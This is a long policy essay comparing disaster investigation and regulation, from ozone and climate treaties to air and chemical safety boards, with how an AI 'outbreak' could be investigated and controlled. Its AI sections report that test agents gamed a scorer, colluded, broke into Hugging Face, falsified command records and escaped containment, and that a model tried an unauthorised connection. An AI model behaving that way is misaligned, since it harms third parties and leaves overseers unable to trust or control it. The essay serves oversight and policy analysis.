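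Sunstein argues that the United States expected to gain enormously from the Montreal Protocol and to lose from the Kyoto Protocol. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion, a ratio of about 170 to 1. Even if no other country had acted, the same cuts would have brought the United States $1,373 billion in benefits. For Kyoto, Sunstein used estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the American benefits at $12 billion and the costs at $325 billion, or about four cents of benefit per dollar of cost.

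The benefits were so low partly because the treaty put no limits on China, India or other developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The cost ranged from $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits to $852 billion with no trading. Even the lowest cost was more than seven times the benefits.

Sunstein's explanation also fits the governments that changed sides. Britain earned a lot from exporting CFCs and resisted controls on them. It later supported Kyoto, whose targets Sunstein thinks demanded little of it. Russia and Eastern Europe stood to gain about $112 billion from permits. A theory that some governments care more about the environment would not easily explain why Britain and the United States swapped positions.

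Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a US official for most of the 1990s, disputes this account. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), he writes that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis strongly influenced American climate policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration with close ties to the oil industry, and a Senate that was refusing environmental treaties in general. The Senate had also not approved the Law of the Sea convention, which industry, environmental groups, the security establishment and two presidents supported. President George W. Bush reportedly said it "wouldn't be cool" when a member of Magraw's staff asked him why he would not sign Kyoto.

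The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of who would pay, not that they had read the estimates. The oil industry's opposition is itself a sign of high costs. The Law of the Sea is a better example for Magraw, because the treaty stalled even though the main interest groups agreed.

Magraw's more damaging objection is that Kyoto was only the first of several planned steps, so an estimate of what it would achieve alone is a poor measure of its value. Most of what the Montreal Protocol achieved likewise came from later adjustments and amendments. But Kyoto's members had much less success in getting large emitters to accept further cuts.

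Magraw thinks Sunstein also plays down how many activities cause climate change. This seems to be the decisive difference from ozone depletion. As Jehn points out, CFCs were one product among many for the companies that made them, whereas oil companies have almost nothing else to sell besides oil. The Montreal Protocol could ban trade in a narrow class of goods with countries outside it, but nearly all traded goods take fossil fuel to make.

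Climate negotiations had several of the eight features. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does similar damage wherever it comes from, governments can estimate their emissions, and an international scientific panel has assessed the evidence since 1988. But in 1997 negotiators lacked cheap substitutes for fossil fuels and producers who could profit from the change, so expert assessment and regular meetings were not enough by themselves.

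Methyl bromide, which the Montreal Protocol also covers, supports the same conclusion. Farmers used this poisonous gas to sterilize soil before planting crops such as strawberries. The treaty had the same panels, voting rules and trade restrictions as for CFCs, but this time an organized group of users expected to lose from a ban. American growers lobbied for an exemption wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", and this vague wording delayed the phaseout by several years, according to Jehn. Research had already suggested that farmers could replace the chemical fairly easily. Nitrous oxide, which also depletes ozone and comes mostly from agriculture, is still outside the treaty.

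### Two boards built on the same model

Air accident investigation can similarly be compared with the investigation of chemical disasters. In 1990, after growing frustration that existing agencies did not investigate major chemical disasters adequately, Congress created the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) and modelled it on the NTSB. The CSB began work in 1998. It has five seats and can only make recommendations, not impose fines.

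Like the NTSB, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidents but does not enforce regulations. Inspectors from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly look for violations of existing rules. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, explained in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026) that the CSB can also identify causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers. After a toxic release killed a worker at a DuPont plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the CSB pointed to postponed maintenance and poor communication between the plant's operators.

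By its own count, the CSB has made 1,061 recommendations and closed 932 of them, or 88 percent. This rate isn't comparable to the NTSB's adoption rate of more than 80 percent, because the CSB can close a recommendation that the recipient never adopted. The CSB has also been slow. The magazine Safety + Health reported that the EPA's inspector general once told the CSB to plan how to finish investigations that had been open for more than three years. The CSB has since cleared its backlog with reports that contained 161 recommendations, according to its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026).

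The CSB and the NTSB differ most in size. The CSB has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, while the NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025. Catherine Sandoval, a former CSB member, said in Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* (2026) that there are about eight reported chemical incidents a month and that the board can investigate only a small share. It has had to prioritize those with the most deaths or the widest effects, which leaves it little capacity to learn from near misses.

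President Trump proposed eliminating the CSB in five budget requests between 2017 and 2025 and again for the 2027 fiscal year, on the grounds that it duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Congress has refused each time so far. For 2026 it approved $14 million for the agency by large majorities in both chambers, according to Safety + Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026).

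On May 26, 2026, a 900,000-gallon tank of caustic liquid failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported that a House committee was about to debate cutting the agency's budget to $8.2 million, but approved $14 million instead. The disaster may have changed some minds, but the House had also started at $8.2 million and ended at $14 million the year before, without a disaster on that scale.

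In June 2026, three of the CSB's five seats were vacant. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that a stopgap law was keeping federal agencies at their 2026 funding until December 11. On November 20, Steptoe reported that Congress was no closer to agreeing on what would follow.

The contrast shows that having an independent investigator with no power to punish is not enough. A larger budget might still not make the CSB as effective as the NTSB, because the industries differ too. A repair to one Boeing 737 can apply to thousands of others, whereas chemical plants vary much more. Airlines also need their passengers to feel safe, but most people who live near a chemical plant are not its customers.

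### When disasters lead to learning

Birkland's *After Disaster* offers a useful comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes because the same Congress dealt with both. He found that seismologists and engineers had organized around earthquakes and had proposals for reducing the damage, so an earthquake drew attention to prevention. No comparable group had organized around hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for victims. This supports the idea that expertise must be in place before the event. Geography could also explain some of the difference, since California had many of the most damaging earthquakes and could afford to prepare for the next one.

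Expertise does not help much if politicians act before the experts have finished. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland follows aviation security through the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and the attacks of September 11. Many people at first assumed that a bomb had destroyed Flight 800. Eight days after the crash, President Clinton announced a commission under Vice President Al Gore, which later recommended better detection of explosives. Better detection may have been worthwhile, but it could not have prevented the fuel-tank explosion that destroyed the plane. A reform that addressed this cause took longer.

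Targeted reform is harder still after financial crises, because investigators may never agree on what caused them. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 crisis, in July 2010. The commission Congress had created to investigate the causes reported six months later, and all four of its Republican appointees dissented.

*Policy Shock*, a volume edited by Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener (2017), examines how governments changed regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. In its cases, some crises led to stricter rules, others to a reorganized agency and others to very little. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France kept almost all of its own. The features of the accident cannot explain this difference, since both governments were reacting to the same one. Germany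 had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already planned a phaseout once, whereas France got most of its electricity from nuclear power.

The book also compares temporary commissions of inquiry with permanent safety boards. A commission can attract prominent members and look at a whole industry, including its regulators. But it has to hire staff and learn the subject while politicians are already writing laws, and it usually disbands before anyone can see what became of its advice. A permanent board avoids both problems if accidents are frequent enough to justify keeping one, which is true for aircraft but less clear for nuclear meltdowns.

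### How much interests and luck explain

A sceptic could argue that interests and luck explain the reforms better than most of the features listed here. Johnson & Johnson had a brand to save, DuPont could sell CFC substitutes, airlines needed passengers, and the United States expected to gain 170 times what it spent on protecting the ozone layer. It was also lucky that manufacturers already knew how to make tamper-evident seals and that CFC substitutes turned out to be cheaper than almost anyone had predicted.

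Much of this is right, but two of the features still matter, even if they are described differently. An affordable remedy helps because it costs potential objectors less, and producers who can gain from a rule have a reason to support it. The contrasts with climate and methyl bromide suggest that these two features matter most for getting a reform adopted. The number of producers matters much less.

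But interests explain whether a reform passes better than whether it addresses the cause. The 1,500-hour rule for pilots and explosives detection after Flight 800 both had determined supporters, but neither addressed the cause of the crash that prompted it. Even a popular, cheap reform has to act on a link in the causal chain that future cases would share. Someone has to identify that link, so expertise that exists before the crisis also matters, whatever the interests involved.

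Evidence can also change people's beliefs about their interests, as it seems to have done at DuPont in March 1988. Sunstein himself thinks the ozone negotiations made some governments more aware of what they stood to gain. This effect has limits, though, since strawberry growers lobbied to keep methyl bromide despite evidence that they could manage without it.

The members of the Montreal Protocol depended less on luck because they built in repeated reviews, which gave them many chances to find cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. If each review had a one-in-four chance of finding a substitute, a government that held one review would probably find nothing, but one that held five would have a 76 percent chance of success. The real odds are unknown and differ between chemicals.

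The evidence for separating the investigator from the regulator is the most mixed. The FDA achieved reform without this separation, and the CSB struggles despite having it. Separation probably matters most when the regulator may have contributed to the harm. In 1982 the FDA had little to hide, because no federal rule had required tamper-evident packaging for medicines. The FAA, by contrast, was responsible for the helicopter route involved in the Washington collision.

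## Whether an AI outbreak could be investigated like an air crash

An investigation is hard to keep independent when the company that may be at fault holds nearly all the evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the closest precedent for a rogue AI outbreak, but it was an escape from a test. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers and their activity faded as their runs ended, so they were never a population that could sustain itself on outside machines.

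According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was using a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal research model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and relied on isolation to contain them. Between July 11 and 13, agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials.

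### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation and announced it the same day (OpenAI, 2026). The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The terms appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

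The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Each transcript recorded what one agent did, along with its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

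To check for missing evidence, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. This was a good test because it did not rely on OpenAI's word that the data were complete.

### What the logs established

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be done, so they looked for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be hacked in the way the task requires.

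They soon found a general method for producing the right answers. But they believed the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

Air accident investigators rarely get an account of motives as detailed as a model's written reasoning. A cockpit recorder doesn't capture what pilots think unless they say it. The model's reasoning may not fully reflect what drives its choices, but it helped the investigators distinguish an attempt to fool a scorer from, say, an attempt to steal data for its own sake.

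The logs also had a weakness that flight recorders do not, because the agents could make them misleading. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to notice. The agents' main target was the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) noted that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

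Some transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models involved in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught that error but expected they had missed others, and they could not rule out that Sol had lied to them.

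The NTSB keeps manufacturers out of its analysis, but METR and Redwood had less choice because three people could not have read the transcripts in six days. With more time, they could have repeated the analysis with another developer's model and looked into any disagreements.

### The questions nobody outside could ask

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question, which was useful because the impossible tasks turned out to be an important contributing cause.

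But the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its plans to prevent another. They also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, although METR had just urged that investigations cover this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreed period ran only from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from its last week.

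OpenAI investigated the rest itself, and its findings suggest that the most important links may lie there. Its agents began leaving each other messages in May, and one of its teams noticed some of this activity late that month. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised there was no need to stop it. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It took the system offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests two days later, and the agents reached the internet again the day after that.

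Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the message board, and that some early signals could have prompted them to act sooner. It deserves credit for publishing this. Still, an air accident board would ask why the responders let the run continue, what their instructions were and whether they felt pressure to keep the tests on schedule. In the 1974 near miss at Dulles, too, some people knew of the danger but the warning did not reach everyone who needed it.

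OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training of the models involved. In one training task, an agent was rewarded for copying a hidden reference answer, which made similar behaviour more likely. If training taught the models to cheat, future incidents could share this cause even if they involve a different test and a different victim.

| | NTSB after an airliner crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
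|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The board, by law | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Access to evidence | Right of entry and subpoenas | Data on request |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site, four weeks in all |
| Scope | Anything that contributed, including the regulator | Seven questions about the agents |
| Company's role | Helps collect facts and can submit its own findings publicly | Supplied data, commented on the text and could redact it |
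| Reproducing the failure | Often possible | Not with the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Public evidence | A docket of factual reports | A report with up to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |
| Remedies | Recommendations, which the FAA must answer | Out of scope |

The voluntary approach had advantages. The investigators started eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role and published four weeks later, whereas the NTSB took four years to determine what caused the Flight 800 explosion. OpenAI also expanded their access twice. Locking away the main model was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of test that had revealed the cause of the Comet crashes.

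One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, nonetheless called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the NTSB's level of access. The investigators themselves gave a better reason for wanting legal powers, which let the NTSB investigate crashes without an airline's goodwill. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

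### The board that Washington already tried

The United States has tried a computing equivalent of the NTSB. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board after Russian spies broke into federal agencies' networks through software made by the company SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set up the board in February 2022. Its members were government officials and private-sector experts who kept their regular jobs, so some worked for competitors of the companies they might have to investigate.

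The board published three reports. The first, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, a free software component built into many other programs. The board warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The second, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies with fairly simple methods such as hijacking phone numbers. The third, in April 2024, covered Chinese hackers who had read the emails of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and blamed a series of errors and a corporate culture that neglected security.

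That last report shows that a board can be blunt without the power to compel anyone. Microsoft cooperated, and the board's questions led the company to correct a public statement about the likely cause. But the board never learned how the hackers had obtained the digital key they used, because Microsoft didn't know either. Subpoena power would not have helped, since nobody had kept the relevant logs.

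The board's lack of subpoena power would have mattered more with a company that refused to cooperate. The board also never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, which had led to its creation.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks, and it never published a report on the intrusions. Because an executive order had created the board, the administration could end its work without asking Congress.

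### Proposals for a new investigator

State laws already require AI developers to report some safety incidents. But *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at OpenAI, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it could investigate only after a clear trigger, would have to stick to the incident, and would keep some information confidential. One agency would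 take priority so that a company did not face overlapping investigations.

Members of Congress have introduced two bills with similar aims. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, proposed a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes the board as an independent body that would have subpoena power but no regulatory role, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. The board would also examine failures of government oversight and collect anonymous reports of near misses.

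On November 18 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board could not regulate or assign liability. Its members would need a majority vote to open an investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Neither article mentions subpoenas, which are central to Markey's bill.

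Markey's design follows the lessons of aviation more closely. A board inside CISA might have to judge whether CISA itself had ignored a warning or given bad advice, and the NTSB had the same problem until it left the Department of Transportation in 1975. The ROOT CAUSE Act has the advantage of sponsors from both parties. A statute would give either board more protection than the Cyber Safety Review Board had, though the recent dismissals of NTSB members show that a statute no longer guarantees board members' jobs.

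Both bills are about cyber incidents, which could make them a poor fit for AI outbreaks. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyber incident, but a network specialist might explain only how the agents got out. To explain why they tried to, an investigator needs people who understand how companies train models. An AI agent could also do serious harm without hacking anything, for example by misusing access its owner gave it.

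Like the air safety bills, both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and that should help Markey. But some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees. They may find it easier to hold hearings than to create a board, and televised hearings tend to be better for assigning blame than for finding causes.

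Other efforts are voluntary. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA issued guidance on "control incidents" involving AI. A common term can help companies recognize and compare such incidents.

The AI industry also has a reporting scheme called SAFE, modelled on aviation. AI companies would find it harder than pilots do to report anonymously. Thousands of pilots fly into the same airports, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a report about a thousand agents sharing a message board would probably reveal its source. Competitors might also use the details. An industry scheme therefore needs to send reports to a body that has no stake in the companies' competition and no power over them, just as NASA has no power over pilots.

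### Liability and the incentive to hide

Reporting becomes less attractive if a report can lead to a lawsuit. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill on liability for harm from AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has opposed exempting AI companies from liability, saying that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold them "liable for what they build and generate". FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports his remark and a Treasury nominee's refusal to say who should pay if a rogue agent emptied a customer's bank account.

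The case for liability is that a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. If OpenAI had faced a large bill for any break-in, its staff might have stopped the ExploitGym run in June. But liability also gives a company a reason to keep quiet about an accident that nobody has traced to it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an incident would cost a company $100 million in damages, and that a company that stays silent has a 20 percent chance of being found out. Staying silent would cost it $20 million on average, compared with $100 million for reporting. A fine for concealment would have to reach $400 million to make the two options cost the same. If the law halved the damages for companies that report, a fine of $150 million would be enough. But victims would then bear some of the loss unless someone else compensated them.

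Full immunity would remove the fear of reporting, but it would also protect a company that had ignored obvious warnings. Aviation offers partial protection. It excuses only the honest mistakes that pilots report, and litigants can use the NTSB's factual findings in lawsuits, but not its conclusions.

If aviation's rules applied to the events of summer 2026, the messages that agents exchanged in May would count as a near miss, and whoever reported them would have some protection. The break-in would count as an accident, which that protection does not cover. Hugging Face could sue and use the timeline and logs as evidence, but not the investigators' opinion of what caused the attack. Companies would still be liable for negligence, without every investigation turning into a trial. These rules would work best if the law also punished concealment, because neither investigators nor courts can examine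 an incident that a company successfully hides.

### Agents outside the laboratory

The July investigation succeeded partly because OpenAI owned the computers, the models and the logs. Investigators of a real outbreak might have none of these.

If agents ran on hijacked machines, or on servers rented under a false name, there might be no record of their reasoning. Investigators would have to work from the victims' records, which could show what an agent did but not what it was trying to achieve. Some of these records might be missing too. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several US banks moved their own agents' activity records out of the agents' reach after the Hugging Face break-in. This precaution is cheap, and requiring such logs would do for AI what flight recorders did for aircraft, but only for agents whose operators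 follow the rules.

Investigators would also need to find out where an agent came from. Banks already struggle to tell whether an agent in a customer's account is acting for the customer or has gone rogue, according to Axios reporting cited in Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*. In July, OpenAI could match its own records with Hugging Face's. Without a developer willing to compare records, Hugging Face might have spent much longer looking for a human hacker.

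More than one model may also contribute to an incident. On July 19, agents from a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. The second group did not need to repeat all of the first group's work, so investigators who examined only one of the models would have missed part of the causal chain.

Altered copies would make this even harder. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further or remove its safeguards. Investigators who found a crack in one Comet learned something about every Comet, because the factory had built them to the same design. But a finding about the original model might not apply to an altered copy, and the developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that the alteration caused the harm.

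Finally, the developer may be in another country. The Canadian company Cohere reported that Qwen, a model developed in China, had tried to make an unauthorized connection to a server in China during a test. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet access, and the incident does not prove that anyone meant harm. Cohere could describe what the model had done, but only the developer could show how it had trained the model. Annex 13 brings the country that designed an aircraft into a crash investigation, but no treaty does the same for the country where an AI model was developed.

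Investigators can gather some evidence without the developer's help, as scientists did when they traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China. Internet providers and cloud companies could similarly look for unusual traffic. But AI agents may be harder to trace than CFC-11, which is the same chemical whoever makes it. Agents can try to avoid detection, and those of July 2026 had already experimented with falsifying their records.

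### The outages of November 2026

If the evidence is this poor, officials will be tempted to guess. A series of technical failures in the United States in November 2026 showed how easily officials might blame AI.

On the afternoon of November 13, communications failed at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for controlling high-altitude traffic. The FAA stopped flights across the country for about four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 9,000. Microsoft's email service and JPMorgan Chase's banking services also failed within about a week.

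The FAA quickly found the source of its problem. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing old copper lines with fibre, and new routers at sites in Arkansas and Texas had begun to flood the network with data. By the next day, the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, had said he had seen no evidence of anything related to AI (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*).

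A router misconfiguration, which news reports often give as the cause of the ground stop, was only one possibility. Bedford asked whether the fault lay in the installation, the configuration or the router itself, and a spokesperson for the manufacturer said the routers "did not fail", according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). As of November 15, officials had not determined the root cause (MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

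The next day, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on Fox News that AI might be behind the outages. He cited an unnamed person in the technology industry who believed that AI was rewriting code faster than old systems could handle. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Transportation had already said there was "no possible way" that the FAA's AI planning software had played a part. Microsoft said its outage came from an earlier network upgrade, not AI.

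The failures may not have had a common cause. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, compared that week's outages with the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Senator Chuck Schumer thought it too coincidental that they all happened within a few days, but failures happen every week, and people are more likely to see a pattern when two of them are famous.

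AI may still have contributed indirectly. Two unnamed people told the news site Nextgov/FCW that most of the wider outages seemed to come from efforts to fix software flaws quickly with AI (The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026)). If they are right, companies should test repairs more carefully and warn customers before taking systems offline. Tighter controls on rogue agents would not solve that problem, and neither remedy would have stopped two new routers from flooding the FAA's network.

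Nobody seems to have acted on Mullin's theory, so it did little harm beyond taking up attention. If the FAA had responded by switching off its AI planning software, it would have lost a useful tool and the flights would have stayed on the ground. Instead, it disabled the feature that was flooding the network, on the faulty routers and about 60 similar ones, while L3Harris cut off the two sites. The FAA knew how to stop the flooding before it knew why the routers had malfunctioned.

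Officials could also make the opposite mistake and rule out AI too soon. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

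## Whether the cause of an AI outbreak could be removed as these causes were

Like a capsule poisoning, an AI outbreak would require several conditions at once: a model able to break into computers, a tendency to do so without permission, a way out of the developer's systems, machines to run on, and defenders too slow to stop it. If investigators established how the outbreak happened, a remedy could address any of these conditions, provided that someone could apply it without too much expense or disruption.

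Several writers have looked to the Montreal Protocol for such a remedy. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body, cites the move from CFCs to "safer HFC technology" as a precedent. That example is also a warning, since governments later had to limit HFCs too. The podcast Your Undivided Attention asked Susan Solomon, who helped to explain the ozone hole, what the treaty could teach people about uncontrollable AI. According to the episode's summary, all 198 countries signed in Montreal, which makes the treaty look easier than it was. China and India stayed out until the 1990s.

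*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. It warns that, compared with the problems such treaties usually deal with, AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately.

### A safer kind of agent

CFCs did harm by carrying chlorine to the stratosphere, which was not why people bought them, and refrigerators cool just as well with a different coolant. With AI agents, the useful and dangerous properties overlap. Companies pay for agents that can work unsupervised for hours, get around obstacles and use a command line, and an agent needs the same abilities to set itself up on somebody else's computer.

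But the overlap is only partial, since an agent that answers customers' questions doesn't need to run code or hold passwords. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for building AI tools instead of highly autonomous general systems. Customers also gain nothing from an agent's willingness to break rules, so better training comes closest to a true substitute. Correcting a training task that rewards cheating, such as the one OpenAI found, should be cheap. Knowing whether the correction worked is harder, because no test for whether a model will cheat is as reliable as a chemist's test for chlorine in a compound.

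A complete substitute may still appear, even though none exists today. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* argues that the ozone treaty pushed companies toward goals that were out of reach at first, and disputes the common view that the problem was easy because industry already had the alternatives. Charles Sabel and David Victor, who study international cooperation, also credit the treaty's institutions with encouraging experiments and monitoring the results, according to the International Science Council.

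A deadline for safer agents might speed up research in the same way. But exemptions would be riskier than they were for CFCs. The CFCs that members exempted for asthma inhalers did little damage because they were a small fraction of what the world had once used. With AI, a single exempted model could start an outbreak.

### Few makers, many copies

Only about 15 companies made ozone-depleting substances when the ozone hole became known, according to a source cited in the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* points out that when there are few companies, fewer actors can block a deal.

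Advanced AI looks similar at first. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a few factories make virtually all of the best AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips, so a government that wanted to watch for such a project could start by tracking them.

The similarity ends once the model exists, because a model can be copied, while every additional tonne of CFC-12 has to be manufactured. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which somebody could copy in a little over two hours on a connection of one gigabit per second. The same model can run on a cluster of a few chips.

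Barnett thinks that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because one government could not prove to another that it had deleted every copy. He rates the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI, but his argument applies to any model that people would later want to withdraw, whether or not they agree with the institute about how dangerous AI is.

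The small number of producers therefore helps only if a rule takes effect before a model is released for download. Models that anyone can already download may be too weak to sustain an outbreak today, but people can improve them, and the original developers cannot recall them.

### Who would gain from a common rule

DuPont wanted its competitors to face the same limits it expected to face at home. A large AI developer could have a similar interest. If it already pays for security, testing and outside audits, a common rule would stop its rivals from undercutting it by skipping them.

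The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing power used in advanced AI. Developers could pay less by investing in evaluation and safeguards. Regulators would audit companies at random and raise the penalties for repeated violations.

Other companies would lose. A rule against releasing dangerous weights would hurt developers whose business or reputation depends on giving their models away. A cap on computing power would also reduce chip makers' sales. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues report. DuPont could make up for lost CFC sales by selling the same customers something else. Perhaps Nvidia could do the same if a rule required chips with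 built-in monitoring, because customers would then have to replace their old chips.

### Capping computing power

The nearest equivalent to tonnes of CFCs is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval to train with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and that training would be monitored. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

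Inspectors could plausibly enforce this, because the chips are expensive and specialized, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. But the agreement is meant to prevent AI much smarter than people, so it would leave existing models in use, including some whose training exceeded its limit on computation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was trained with about four times the permitted amount.

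A bigger problem is that the same amount of computing power produces more capable models every year as training methods improve. The ozone depletion potential of CFC-12 can stay fixed because a tonne of it destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100 times the permitted amount today would therefore fit under the cap in about four years at the slowest rate, or 14 months at the fastest.

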